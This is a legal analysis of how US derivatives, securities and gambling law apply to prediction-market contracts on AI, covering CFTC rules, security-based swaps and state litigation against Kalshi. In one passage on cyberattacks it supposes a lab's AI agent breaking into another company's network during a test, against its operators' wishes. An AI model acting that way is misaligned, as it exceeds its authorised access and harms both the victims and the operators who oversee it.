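To self-certify a contract under Regulation 40.2(a), an exchange sends the CFTC the contract's terms, a short explanation and a certification that the contract complies with the Act and the CFTC's rules. The filing only has to reach the CFTC by the opening of business on the business day before trading starts. The exchange also publishes the filing on its website.

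Kalshi self-certified OAIGOOGLE, a contract on the gap between the best OpenAI and Google models on Arena, in 2024. The filing gave the wrong category and was ambiguous about negative gaps, but these flaws would not have stopped Kalshi from opening trading, because the CFTC does not have to approve a self-certified contract first.

An exchange that wants more certainty can ask the CFTC to approve a contract in advance. The CFTC then has 45 days to decide and can extend that period, so this route is too slow for a contract on next week's top model. If an exchange certifies a contract falsely, the CFTC can suspend the listing while it brings proceedings. An exchange that certifies a doubtful contract therefore takes a legal risk, but the CFTC will probably act only after trading has started.

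### Contracts that are easy to manipulate

Core Principle 3 of the Act allows an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". With a wheat future, the main worry is that someone will buy up enough wheat to distort the price. With an event contract, someone might cause or prevent the event, or tamper with the source that reports it.

In its June proposal, the CFTC reasoned that no one player can normally determine the final score of a game, because it depends on what many players do over a long period, and that a player who tried would leave a trail of odd performances. One pitcher, however, can decide the outcome of a contract on a single pitch. This passage concerns sports contracts under the Special Rule, but the comparison also helps with AI. An Arena rank depends on thousands of votes. A FrontierMath score depends on a model's answers to hundreds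 of problems, and on whether the people running the test mark them honestly. The managers of one company set a release date and can move it by a day for any number of ordinary reasons. The CFTC expects surveillance to catch a tennis player who deliberately loses points, but it is hard to see what surveillance could find in a short delay to a product launch.

In March 2026 CFTC staff issued an advisory on contracts whose outcomes one person or a small group can decide. *Game Plan or Game Changer*, a summary by the law firm Katten, connects the advisory with an exchange's duty to avoid contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation. The advisory does not have the force of a regulation and did not make such contracts illegal. An exchange can still expect closer questions about a release-date contract than about a leaderboard contract.

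In September, the CFTC warned about contracts on whether a person will say certain words, interact with someone or attend an event, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. Traders call these mention markets. The CFTC considers the risk of manipulation higher in these markets and expects exchanges to address it before listing them.

Kalshi's AGI contract is close to a mention market, because OpenAI can settle it by saying a few words. The warning may not apply, because a company's formal statement differs from one person's remark, and Kalshi certified the contract more than two years before the warning. Even so, Kalshi could require a written statement from the company, so that an executive would be less likely to settle the contract by accident, as Greg Brockman nearly did in September.

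### The Special Rule and the Kalshi case

The Special Rule, section 5c(c)(5)(C) of the Act, covers event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is unlawful under any federal or state law. The CFTC can add similar activities by rule or regulation. It "may determine" that such a contract is contrary to the public interest, but it is not required to. If it makes that determination, exchanges may not list the contract.

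Milbank's *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that the 2011 regulation is stricter than the statute. Under Regulation 40.11, an exchange "shall not list for trading" a contract on one of these activities, so the ban may apply automatically, even if the CFTC has never considered whether the particular contract is harmful. The regulation also covers contracts that involve, relate to or reference the activities, so a contract could fall under it merely by mentioning a crime.

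The main court case on the Special Rule concerned elections. In 2023 the CFTC barred Kalshi from listing contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. It argued that betting on an election was gaming, and that the contracts involved unlawful activity because many states ban such bets. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 a federal district court in Washington ruled in its favour. The court held that the Special Rule did not apply because it looked at the event underlying the contract, not the act of trading it, and elections are neither games nor illegal. It so never considered whether the contracts were contrary to the public interest, as Mayer Brown's *The Odds Are In* (2026) notes. The appeals court dismissed the CFTC's appeal in May 2025.

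The ruling matters for AI because the CFTC's argument would have applied to far more than election contracts. Anyone who buys an event contract stakes money on an outcome, and if that were enough to make the contract "involve" gaming, the Special Rule would cover every event contract, including one on FrontierMath.

In May 2024, while the case was under way, the CFTC proposed to ban all contracts involving the five activities and to define gaming broadly enough to include staking money on "a contest of others". A monthly race between Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for first place on Arena fits that phrase fairly well, so the proposal might have ended the most popular kind of AI contract. The CFTC withdrew the proposal on 4 February 2026 under a new chairman, Michael Selig.

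### The regulation of 4 December 2026

The new regulation amends Regulation 40.11 and adds a long explanation, Appendix F. It narrows what it means for a contract to involve an activity. According to Gayed (2026), *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, a contract involves one of the five activities only if something that happens in that activity determines how the contract settles. A contract on whether a player will score a touchdown therefore involves a game, but a contract on how many people will attend does not, because attendance is not part of the play. Katten used both examples in discussing the June proposal.

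The CFTC also settled on a narrow definition of gaming as the "game itself", such as a sports match, and rejected definitions that focus on gambling as too broad, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). The narrow definition follows the reasoning in the Kalshi case. Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting* adds that the CFTC reaffirmed that election contracts are not open to the same scrutiny.

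If a contract involves one of the activities, the CFTC decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. The CFTC explained the factors in detail in the June version of Appendix F, and news reports describe the same kind of weighing in the final version.

Price discovery comes first, meaning whether prices could inform any economic, commercial or financial decision. The CFTC requires only that somebody could use the price, even if nobody uses the contract itself as insurance. For example, a property firm might look at contracts on a local team when deciding how to protect its investment near the stadium. Most AI contracts could meet this standard. A company choosing which lab's model to build its software on has some use for a market on which lab will be ahead next year.

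The CFTC also considers whether traders can know anything about the event. It views a contract less favorably if only one person or a few insiders have any insight and the law bars them from trading. Its examples are the location of a military attack and a referee's calls in a particular game. A contract on whether a lab will secretly pause a training run would be weak on this point, since outsiders would have almost no information. Traders would have more information about a leaderboard contract, because anyone can try the models and watch the votes come in.

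The CFTC also considers the integrity of the market. It looks for clear, objective and publicly verifiable settlement criteria, and considers whether a contract could encourage people to leak, steal or buy confidential information, and whether the exchange can resolve disputes and keep insiders out. The FrontierMath contract on Polymarket would do poorly on clarity because it does not define "FrontierMath Exam". However, the CFTC applies these factors only to contracts that involve one of the five activities, and a mathematics test does not. An exchange's general duties under the Act would still apply to such a contract.

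The CFTC will count it in a contract's favour if a ban would push traders to foreign exchanges with less supervision. Polymarket's international platform makes this a realistic concern. But the argument is strongest for popular contracts, including harmful ones, so the CFTC would have to give it little weight when the contract itself creates a danger.

The CFTC has up to 90 days to review a contract. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), relaying a report by Cointelegraph, adds that a review must begin within 10 days of the contract's listing. These periods are long compared with the life of many AI contracts. If Kalshi listed a one-week contract and the CFTC opened a review on the tenth day, the contract would have paid out three days earlier. The review could still stop Kalshi from listing the same contract again. Under the 2011 regulation, the CFTC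 asks an exchange to suspend trading during a review. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* (2026) warned that, under the June proposal, people could still trade a contract before the CFTC found it contrary to the public interest.

The final regulation keeps the main features of the June proposal, including the two-step review, the narrow meaning of "involve" and the definition of gaming as the game itself. The deadline for opening a review may be new. DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming* reported that in the June version, the 90-day review period began when the CFTC determined that a contract might involve one of the activities, and the head of the agency's market oversight division could start a review. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) confirms that the final version keeps the 90 days and the power to add similar activities.

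The biggest practical change from the 2011 regulation is that an exchange will no longer have to worry that a contract's subject makes it illegal from the start. The contract will be lawful under the Special Rule unless the CFTC makes a specific finding against it.

Kalshi's general counsel, Yaakov Roth, called the regulation a "game-changer" for the company's disputes with the states, which mostly concern sport. Bill Miller, head of the American Gaming Association, which represents casinos, expects the CFTC to lose in court. Senator Adam Schiff plans to ask Congress to overturn the regulation, but the measure would have to survive a presidential veto. If a court rejected the CFTC's definition of gaming, the legal status of leaderboard contracts could again become somewhat uncertain, though the dispute is mainly about other contracts.

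The other rules the CFTC issued around the same time do not affect which AI contracts an exchange can list. A final rule of 23 November covers data reporting. A proposal of 3 December would restrict advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers and the use of credit cards to fund accounts.

### Five AI contracts

The table applies these tests to five possible contracts. The CFTC has not published a decision on any of them, so even the firmer answers are based on the law's text and on what exchanges already list.

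| Contract | Does it involve one of the five activities? | Main legal difficulty | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named model leads Arena on a given date | No | Rigged votes | Firm on the Special Rule |
| A model scores 90% on a benchmark | No, unless the benchmark consists of games | Who runs the test, and on which version | Firm for mathematics, untested for games |
| A lab releases a model by a given date | No | One company controls the outcome | Firm on the Special Rule, open on manipulation |
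| A court finds that a lab broke the law | Probably not under the new regulation | Whether the ruling is part of the unlawful activity | Open |
| An AI system is used in a cyberattack, or causes a death | Yes for most attacks, often no for accidental deaths | The public interest, and incentives to cause harm | Fairly firm for attacks, open for deaths |

The Arena contract is the easiest case. Ranking chatbots is not a crime or an act of war, and under the new definition it is not a game either. The CFTC has tolerated such contracts on Kalshi for years, but that is weaker evidence than a ruling, since the agency can leave a contract alone simply because nobody has complained. The exchange must still be satisfied that the votes are hard to rig.

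Most benchmark contracts pass in the same way. A contract on FrontierMath concerns a mathematics test, and whether its terms are precise enough falls under the exchange's general duties. ARC-AGI-3 is less clear because the models play games. If "gaming" refers to the game itself, the Special Rule might apply, because what happens in a game determines how a contract on an ARC-AGI-3 score settles. The CFTC probably did not have software puzzles in mind. Even if it applied the rule, the contract would probably survive, because the CFTC mainly objects to games of pure chance and contracts on single actions, while an ARC-AGI-3 score depends on skill and combines results from many games.

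A release date involves none of the five activities in the Special Rule, so that rule presents no difficulty. Core Principle 3 is harder to satisfy because a lab's managers can decide the outcome and many of its staff know the schedule before the public does. An exchange could respond by barring the lab's employees and limiting how much one trader can hold. It could also argue that a lab has much more to lose from a mistimed launch than anyone could win on a thinly traded contract. That argument works for the company but is weaker for an individual manager with some influence over the date. These contracts are lawful in practice for now, since exchanges list them openly and the March advisory did not ban them.

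The legal status of a contract on a lab's liability depends heavily on which regulation applies. Under the 2011 regulation, a contract arguably "references" unlawful activity whenever its payout depends on a court finding that someone broke the law. The December regulation covers a contract only if something in the unlawful activity itself determines the payout. A court's ruling is a lawful act that comes afterwards, so a contract on the ruling should be outside the Special Rule. On this reading, the rule would not cover the market on whether the New York Times will win its lawsuit against OpenAI.

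One could reasonably argue the opposite. The court is supposed to decide whether the unlawful act happened, so the act indirectly determines the payout. If the CFTC accepted that argument, the contract would be at serious risk of prohibition. In the June version of Appendix F, the CFTC considered contracts on activity that is illegal under federal law "highly likely" to be contrary to the public interest, with an exception only for general crime rates. One of its reasons was that people with evidence of a specific crime should take it to the authorities instead of trading on it. That concern applies much more to a lab employee who knows that the company has broken a safety law than to an outsider who has read the court papers and thinks the claimant will win.

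Exchanges can reduce the risk by wording contracts carefully. A contract that pays if someone sues a lab depends only on the filing of a lawsuit, which is legal. A contract that pays if a named court rules against the lab is somewhat riskier. A contract that pays if the lab "violates" a law, with exchange staff deciding whether it did, pays out on the unlawful act itself and would probably fall under the Special Rule.

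Cyberattacks are usually federal crimes, so a contract on whether hackers will use an AI system to break into a bank would involve unlawful activity, and the CFTC would very likely bar it. Someone could buy Yes and then carry out the attack. Someone planning an attack could also buy No to make it look unlikely, a risk the CFTC has raised in connection with terrorism. A contract on the total number of AI-assisted attacks that a government agency reports in a year has a better chance, because the CFTC accepts that broad crime statistics can be useful for insurance and planning. The total would have to be large enough that one more attack made little difference.

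The regulation does not address attacks that an AI agent carries out without being told to. Computer-crime laws generally depend on what a person did and intended, so there might be no crime if a lab's agent broke into another company's network during a test, against its operators' wishes. A contract on such a break-in could then fall outside the unlawful-activity category, even though the damage was the same as in a deliberate attack.

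The Special Rule might also not cover a contract on deaths from AI accidents. If a driverless car kills a pedestrian through a software error, the death is not terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, and it may not be a crime. The CFTC's final text warns that sports contracts on injuries or violence "raise public interest concerns", but that warning applies to contracts that already involve gaming. The CFTC could write another rule adding similar activities to those the Special Rule covers, or it could argue that a contract is readily susceptible to manipulation if someone can settle it by hurting people.

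Congress may deal with some of these cases directly. In March 2026 Senator Schiff introduced the DEATH BETS Act, which targets contracts on death and violence, but it had not become law by early December 2026. It would matter most for contracts on accidents, since the CFTC can already bar contracts on assassinations and terrorist attacks. Its effect on AI contracts would depend on how it defines a death contract. For example, the definition might or might not cover a contract on whether a regulator will recall a driverless car after a fatal crash, which is about a safety decision but can pay only if someone dies.

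## When a contract about one company falls under securities law

Kalshi can certify its own contracts only if they fall under the CFTC. Contracts on AI capabilities usually do, because a question such as whether any model will score 90% on a mathematics test is not about one company. Contracts on lab conduct usually are about one company, and Congress placed some contracts of that kind under the SEC as security-based swaps. If a contract on OpenAI's next release is a security-based swap, Kalshi cannot lawfully list it the way it does now, and ordinary customers could trade it only on a securities exchange.

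### The definition

Congress divided these derivatives between the two agencies in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The definition appears in CFTC and SEC's *Joint Request for Comment on Further Definition of “Swap” and “Security-Based Swap”* (2026). A security-based swap meets the general definition of a swap and also depends on one of these:

- a narrow index of securities, roughly one that covers only a few companies
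- a single security or loan, including its value
- an event "relating to a single issuer" of securities, or to the issuers in a narrow index, provided that it "directly affects the financial statements, financial condition, or financial obligations of the issuer"

The event limb is the relevant one for AI labs. It covers a credit default swap, which pays out if a borrower fails to pay its debts, because a default immediately changes the borrower's financial position. Kalshi's contract on the gap between OpenAI's and Google's best models probably falls outside it because the contract concerns two companies. A contract on OpenAI alone meets the single-issuer condition, so whether the limb covers it depends on whether the event directly affects OpenAI's financial position.

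The Securities Exchange Act defines an issuer as anyone who issues or proposes to issue a security. Shares sold privately to investors are securities, so OpenAI can be an issuer even though its shares do not trade on a stock exchange. The legal scholar Ilya Beylin makes this point about private companies in *Prediction Markets and Regulation by Non-Enforcement*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Anthropic was therefore an issuer long before it went public in November 2026, while a university laboratory that has never issued a security is not an issuer.

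A contract on a share price is much easier to place under securities law. Traders who bet on Anthropic's opening price, for example, were betting on the value of a single security. Such a contract may also be an option on a security. Congress excluded those options from the definitions of both swaps and security-based swaps and left them to the SEC. In a letter to the SEC published by Rep. Casten's office, members of Congress argued that contracts on stock prices and stock indexes fit within existing securities law.

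### What changes on the SEC's side

Members of the public can buy a security-based swap only if it trades on a national securities exchange and has a registration statement, the disclosure document that a company files with the SEC before a public offering. Otherwise only "eligible contract participants" may trade it, which for an individual generally means having at least $10 million, so an ordinary trader with $50 in Kalshi's AGI contract would not qualify. Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, stressed the restriction on sales to the public in a comment letter.

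Listing would also take longer, according to a letter for Nasdaq, which runs several securities exchanges (Zecca, 2026). A CFTC exchange has to certify a contract one business day before trading starts, while a specialised SEC trading facility has to certify a security-based swap ten business days before. A national securities exchange cannot self-certify a security-based swap, and the SEC can take up to 240 days to approve its filing. Unless the SEC had approved a whole series in advance, a contract listed there on next month's model release could expire before trading started.

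Options on a security can reach the public more easily, because existing options exchanges can already list them. Zecca urged the SEC to arrange central clearing and exchange trading for security-based swaps removed from CFTC exchanges, warning that they would otherwise move into private deals.

Beylin argues that an exchange that wrongly treats a contract as outside securities law could face private lawsuits for operating as an unlicensed securities exchange. Beylin also argues that the CFTC's authority over swaps would not protect the exchange from state securities law.

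### What the agencies have done in 2026

SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in March 2026 that it was "past time" to clarify whether some event contracts are security-based swaps or options on securities, according to SIFMA (2026), a trade group for securities firms. Orrick's *CFTC and SEC announce memorandum of understanding on regulatory harmonization* (2026) reports that the two agencies signed the memorandum on 11 March and set up a joint initiative, partly to clarify product definitions. The memorandum is not binding and leaves each agency's legal authority unchanged, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026).

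The next day the CFTC issued a general notice on prediction markets (Federal Register, 2026). The notice described the contracts on CFTC-registered exchanges as swaps or futures and added that "other event contracts" might fall under the SEC. This description assumes that everything Kalshi lists falls under the CFTC rather than the SEC, which Kalshi's critics dispute.

In their joint request of 18 June, the agencies asked when an event "directly affects" an issuer and whether they should revise their guidance on credit default swaps. They also asked how to tell an event contract from an option on a security. They did not propose any answers.

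Securities firms gave much more definite replies. Zecca asked the agencies to use an existing procedure for issuing joint interpretations of products whose legal status is unclear, and to have exchanges delist misclassified products until the SEC approves them. Citadel Securities, a large market maker, wrote on 9 September that exchanges should not be able to use self-certification to avoid the SEC, according to The Block. Finance Magnates' *Citadel Securities Wants SEC Oversight of Company-Linked Prediction Bets* reports that the firm also asked the SEC to review new products faster. Nasdaq could gain business if these contracts moved to securities exchanges, but Better Markets, which runs no exchange, reached a similar conclusion.

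Each agency then acted separately. The CFTC's October proposal to write event contracts into the definition of a swap would not reclassify security-based swaps, according to Proskauer's *CFTC Moves To Reinforce Federal Authority Over Event Contracts* (2026). It therefore would not settle whether a contract on OpenAI falls under securities law.

On 13 October the SEC approved a plan by Cboe, an options exchange, to list yes-or-no options on figures that public companies report, according to Mondaq's *FinTech Five*. Each option pays $1 if the figure meets or beats a set level. Positions may not exceed 25,000 standard contracts per expiration date. One standard contract equals 100 of these options, so a position can pay at most $2.5 million. Kalshi had asked the SEC to defer the decision. Trading cannot start until the SEC approves filings for a new clearinghouse.

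The approval shows that the public could trade a $1 contract on company results under securities law, but it does little for contracts on AI labs. The figure has to appear in a report that a public company files with the SEC, which excludes OpenAI for now and also excludes release dates. MEMX, another securities exchange, has applied to list "securities event contracts" as options. That application was still pending in September, according to National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks*.

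The December regulation on the Special Rule, announced in Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026), does not change when a contract about one company falls under securities law. As of early December 2026, the SEC and CFTC do not appear to have issued a joint rule or interpretation on company events.

### How direct is "directly"?

The case for the exchanges begins with the fact that an event underlying a swap needs only a "potential" economic consequence, while an event underlying a security-based swap must "directly" affect the issuer's finances. WilmerHale's *Want To Get Into CFTC-Regulated Event Contract Markets?* points out that the second definition is therefore narrower. On a strict reading, the event itself must change what the company owns, owes or earns, and a change that depends on how customers or investors later respond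 would not count.

Beylin instead reads "directly" as referring to how closely the event is tied to the company's finances, so even a tiny effect can be direct. Oil prices, for example, affect airlines only indirectly, so a contract on them is not a security-based swap. Better Markets adopts this reading.

The oil example does not help much, because the price of oil is not an event "relating to a single issuer". The word "directly" must exclude some events that do relate to one company, or it would add nothing to the definition. Beylin's reading is also broad. He suggests that contracts on a New York Knicks game may be security-based swaps, because the game affects the finances of the listed company that owns the team. He suspects that exchanges avoid the subject because sports contracts bring in most of their revenue. A court could treat the Knicks example as a reason to read the definition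 more narrowly.

Zecca proposes an easier test to apply, under which securities law would cover any contract that settles on something a company has disclosed in its securities filings or under Regulation FD, the SEC rule against giving important information to selected investors first. Contracts on other company events would need case-by-case analysis. The test is clear for public companies, but it depends on where a company announced an event instead of on the event's effect, which is what Congress asked about.

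### Four company events

Exchanges treat contracts on a model release as swaps, and the strict reading supports them because releasing a model does not by itself change a lab's finances. Revenue depends on whether customers pay for the model, and many may already have a subscription that includes it. However, Beylin and Zecca both say a contract on Apple's next iPhone probably falls under the SEC's jurisdiction, and a lab that charges per use can start earning from a new model within hours.

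A contract on a model release is still a weaker case for applying securities law than one on a carmaker's quarterly vehicle deliveries, the case raised in Davis Polk's *SEC and CFTC consider updating derivatives classification rules for innovative financial products*. Deliveries are usually sales, while a release only makes sales possible. The exchanges have the better argument if the model is free, but the question is open if it is a paid product. Zecca's test would instead cover releases that Google discloses under Regulation FD, and Anthropic's too since it went public, but would leave OpenAI's to case-by-case analysis.

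The SEC's claim is strongest for an initial public offering, because selling new shares adds money directly to the company's balance sheet. An exchange could best reply by pointing to the contract's terms. Nasdaq's letter reproduces a template used for the question "Will OpenAI officially announce an IPO before March 1, 2027?" The contract pays once the SEC declares the registration statement effective, the company prices the shares, or a stock exchange approves the listing and assigns a ticker symbol. All three normally happen before the company receives any money, and it could still call off the sale. This distinction is weak, because pricing fixes how much the company will raise.

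It is less clear whether securities law covers other contracts on the same IPO. One template pays out when a company announces an offering, even if only in a press release, but an announcement raises no money. Another contract was on whether the investment bank Stifel Financial would take Anthropic public. The choice of bank affects little beyond the company's fees and perhaps the sale price. On Beylin's reading, that might be enough for securities law to apply, since the size of the effect does not matter.

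National Law Review's *Public Company Considerations for Prediction Markets* lists contracts on a chief executive's departure among the contracts linked to companies. The exchanges can argue that replacing the chief executive does not change the accounts, and that any effect on sales or funding depends on how others react. The counterargument is that severance pay is an expense and a departing executive may forfeit shares. A public company must also report the departure to the SEC on Form 8-K, so the contract would fall under Zecca's test. This reporting requirement applies to Anthropic but not yet to OpenAI. The exchanges' view seems stronger here, because severance depends on the executive's employment terms and an executive may leave with nothing.

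Private agreements can attach money to an AGI announcement, so it may be a harder case for the exchanges than its form as a mere statement suggests. Under the terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel verified that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods could end at the same point. The companies have renegotiated their agreement several times, and later terms may have removed the link to AGI.

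If the link remains, the panel's verification would directly change OpenAI's financial obligations. But Kalshi's contract pays on OpenAI's announcement, which the panel might disagree with, so the exchange could still argue that the announcement itself changes nothing. If the link is gone, the SEC's claim is weak unless OpenAI has a similar clause with another investor or lender. An exchange that certifies the contract cannot easily check for such clauses because they are often confidential.

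## Where the contracts may be offered: US states, other countries, offshore exchanges and play money

The CFTC maintains that an exchange registered with it may offer its contracts in every US state. Many states disagree because they regard taking money on an uncertain event as gambling, which needs a state licence or, in Utah, is a crime. Nearly all their cases concern sport, but AI contracts trade on the same exchanges and depend on the same federal statute, so the outcome of those cases will largely decide where Americans can trade AI contracts.

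### Federal law against state gambling law

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, or by implication if it regulates a field so fully that it leaves the states no room or if a state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Kalshi makes all of these arguments, relying mainly on a clause in the Commodity Exchange Act that gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on a designated contract market.

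Kalshi therefore has to show both that its contracts are swaps and that the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction preempts state gambling law. Four federal appeals courts ruled on sports contracts in 2026, and Kalshi won only in the Third Circuit.

| Court and date | State | Is a sports contract a swap? | Does federal law displace state gambling law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit, 6 April | New Jersey | Yes | Yes |
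| Ninth Circuit, 28 August | Nevada | Probably not | Not for sports contracts, but yes for true swaps on a registered exchange |
| Sixth Circuit, 25 September | Ohio, Tennessee | Kalshi has not shown that it is | No, even if it is a swap |
| Fourth Circuit, 17 November | Maryland | One judge said yes, one said no and one left it open | No, by two votes to one |

These rulings were all on preliminary injunctions, which would stop a state from enforcing its law while a lawsuit continues. The judges were assessing how likely Kalshi was to win, so none of the rulings is final.

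In *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty*, the Third Circuit read the definition of a swap literally. Porter (2026), writing for the majority, noted that the event need only be "associated with" a potential economic consequence, and that a game's result can affect sponsors, advertisers and television networks. New Jersey objected that this reading would make bingo and ping-pong swaps too. The majority replied that the CFTC and SEC could write exclusions for such cases.

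The Third Circuit defined the field Congress had occupied as trading on registered exchanges, which is much narrower than gambling. It added that a New Jersey ban would bring back the patchwork of state rules that Congress had replaced in 1974. The ruling is a little weaker than it looks, because Kalshi only had to show a reasonable chance of winning, which in that court means a chance "significantly better than negligible" and can be well below one half.

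The Ninth Circuit agreed with Kalshi about what happens to real swaps. Its opinion, by Nelson (2026), in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad*, held that the Act expressly displaces state regulation of swaps traded on a registered exchange. A state could not regulate weather or interest-rate swaps there, for example. But the court concluded that sports contracts are probably not swaps, for several reasons:

- In ordinary English, people do not call the Dodgers' winning the World Series an "event".
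- The event must have an inherent link to a financial consequence. Later effects on advertisers or local businesses are not enough, because almost anything has effects of that kind.
- If sports bets were swaps, every customer of a Las Vegas sportsbook would be breaking federal law, because a sportsbook is not a registered exchange.
- Congress would not have handed sports betting, on which Americans staked almost $150 billion in 2024, to a derivatives regulator through general words in a financial reform statute.

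The court also relied on the ban on gaming contracts in the CFTC's 2011 regulation. That ground will disappear when the December 2026 regulation takes effect. The CFTC's October rule on licensed sportsbooks is an attempt to answer the point about Las Vegas. The other three reasons remain, and the Ninth Circuit refused to defer to the CFTC on what the statute means. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts* lists, among other open questions, how much weight courts should give the agency's interpretations.

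The Ninth Circuit quoted two of Kalshi's own statements against it. Kalshi had advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states", and in 2024, while defending its election contracts, it had told another appeals court that Congress did not want sports betting on derivatives markets.

The Sixth Circuit ruled against Kalshi for two independent reasons, according to National Law Review. Kalshi had not shown that sports contracts were swaps, and even if they were, the Act did not displace the gambling laws of Ohio and Tennessee, expressly or by implication. The full court refused to rehear the case on 1 December (Perera, 2026, *6th Circ. Leaves Ohio, Tenn. Win Against Kalshi Intact*).

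The Fourth Circuit ruled 2–1 against Kalshi, but no two judges agreed on a reason, so the ruling gives little guidance on contracts outside sport. CBS News' *Kalshi loses appeal to prevent Maryland from enforcing state gambling laws* reports that Judge Roger Gregory assumed the contracts were swaps but found that Congress had not clearly taken away Maryland's power over sports gambling. Judge Stephanie Thacker voted for Maryland because sports contracts are not swaps. The third judge thought they are swaps and sided with Kalshi.

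### The Supreme Court petitions

New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to hear its case on 2 September 2026, according to NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026). The petition is No. 26-299. Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia filed in support in October (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026). The National Football League and the Cabazon Band, a Native American tribe, also asked the Court to hear the case.

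By early November the Court had three petitions pending from two of the appeals court cases, according to the law professor Steve Vladeck's newsletter. Vladeck considered it certain that the Court would eventually rule. The appeals courts disagree about the meaning of a federal statute, which is the usual reason for the Court to take a case. News reports in the second half of November still described its intervention as likely, so it had apparently not yet accepted a case.

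The Court normally has to accept a case by January to hear it in the same term. If it accepts one by then, it could rule by the middle of 2027. Otherwise the states and the exchanges will probably wait until 2028 for a ruling.

### States that are not waiting

On 28 October 2026 Utah filed felony charges against Kalshi and its co-founders, Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara. Boston 25 News' *Utah charges Kalshi and its founders* lists 13 charges under the state's gambling ban and one of profiting from illegal activity. *Utah levels criminal charges against Kalshi and some of its executives* (Winslow, 2026) reports that the state accuses them of letting an undercover agent bet on sports. The CFTC had sued Utah the day before the charges to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. The founders were due in court on 4 December.

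Arizona had brought the first criminal case in March, on lesser charges, and a federal judge blocked it in April. Arizona is in the Ninth Circuit, so that court's ruling may allow the state to resume the case.

Utah's civil lawsuit, filed on 20 October, is a greater concern for AI contracts than the criminal case. The state wants a court to stop Kalshi's trading on elections, politics and culture as well as sport. UA.News' *US court allows Maryland to apply gambling law to Kalshi* reports that Utah also sued Susquehanna, a trading firm that makes markets on Kalshi. If states start to pursue market makers, some may stop quoting prices in the markets those states dispute. That would be a particular problem for AI contracts, which have few market makers.

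New York could do Kalshi the most damage because the company has its headquarters there. The state sued in July 2026, and its attorney general later asked a court to stop Kalshi from offering bets in or from New York. According to The Paypers' *Kalshi faces New York restraining order bid after remand*, the CFTC warned that such an order would force Kalshi to stop all operations. Someone in Texas would then have been unable to trade an Arena contract because of a dispute about football bets in New York.

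In late November, Judge Melissa Crane refused to shut Kalshi down. On 1 December she issued a narrower order that bars Kalshi from offering new sports contracts to New York users under 21, according to Scripps News' *Judge orders Kalshi to block sports bets from users under 21*. The order does not cover AI contracts, so for now a 19-year-old in New York can bet on which company will have the best AI model. The judge will hear further arguments in January, and the attorney general can still ask for broader restrictions.

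The CFTC has told exchanges to keep operating nationwide without state-by-state restrictions, and by mid-November it had sued 12 states to defend its authority. But courts have ordered Kalshi to stop some trading in several states, and it has complied. Kalshi argued in the Ninth Circuit that blocking Nevadans would breach its federal duty to give traders impartial access. The court answered that licensed gambling companies already use geofencing, which blocks customers by location, and that nothing suggested the CFTC would punish an exchange for doing the same.

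### What each ruling would mean for AI contracts

If the Supreme Court agrees with the Third Circuit, AI contracts would be safe from state gambling law almost everywhere. A potential economic consequence would be enough to make a contract a swap, and most AI contracts should meet that low standard. A state that objected to a particular AI contract would have to complain to the CFTC.

Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, courts would assess each type of AI contract separately. States could not regulate an AI contract that was a swap. To qualify, it would have to pay out on an event in the ordinary sense of the word and have an inherent link to a financial consequence.

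A model release fits both points fairly well. People would naturally call it an event, and a lab that charges for a model releases it to earn money. A contract on which model leads Arena fits them badly. "Who is first at 10:00 AM?" is a question about who won, much like a question about a football match. The financial consequences come later and indirectly, when customers notice the ranking or the lab advertises it. Yet this is the most heavily traded kind of AI contract.

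Benchmark contracts are harder to classify as swaps. No money changes hands when a model scores 90% on FrontierMath, and the score is a result, like a goal difference. An exchange's best argument would be to compare the score with the weather. The Ninth Circuit accepted that weather contracts can be swaps, although a temperature is not a financial measure, presumably because farmers and energy companies lose money in unfavourable weather. A software company whose product will become obsolete once models can do advanced mathematics has a similar risk. The comparison would be stronger if businesses hedged with benchmark contracts, but the FrontierMath market is too small for that.

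Lab conduct contracts have the opposite problem. A closer link between an event and a company's finances makes it easier to classify the contract as a swap, but also as a security-based swap, which the SEC regulates. Anthropic's IPO had an obvious financial consequence and concerned a single company, so a contract on it would pass the Ninth Circuit's test but could count as a security-based swap and lose the CFTC's protection. The safest AI contracts under both sets of rules would concern several companies and something with a direct price, such as the cost of renting AI chips. Few of the popular ones fit that description.

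A better guide may come from Nevada. The Ninth Circuit sent the question of Kalshi's election contracts back to the district court, which had not considered whether they are swaps. Election contracts resemble AI contracts more than football contracts do, since elections have large economic effects that reach people indirectly. If the district court decides that election contracts are swaps, an exchange could make much the same argument for a contract on AI capabilities. If it decides that they are not, Arena contracts would face serious legal risk in Nevada.

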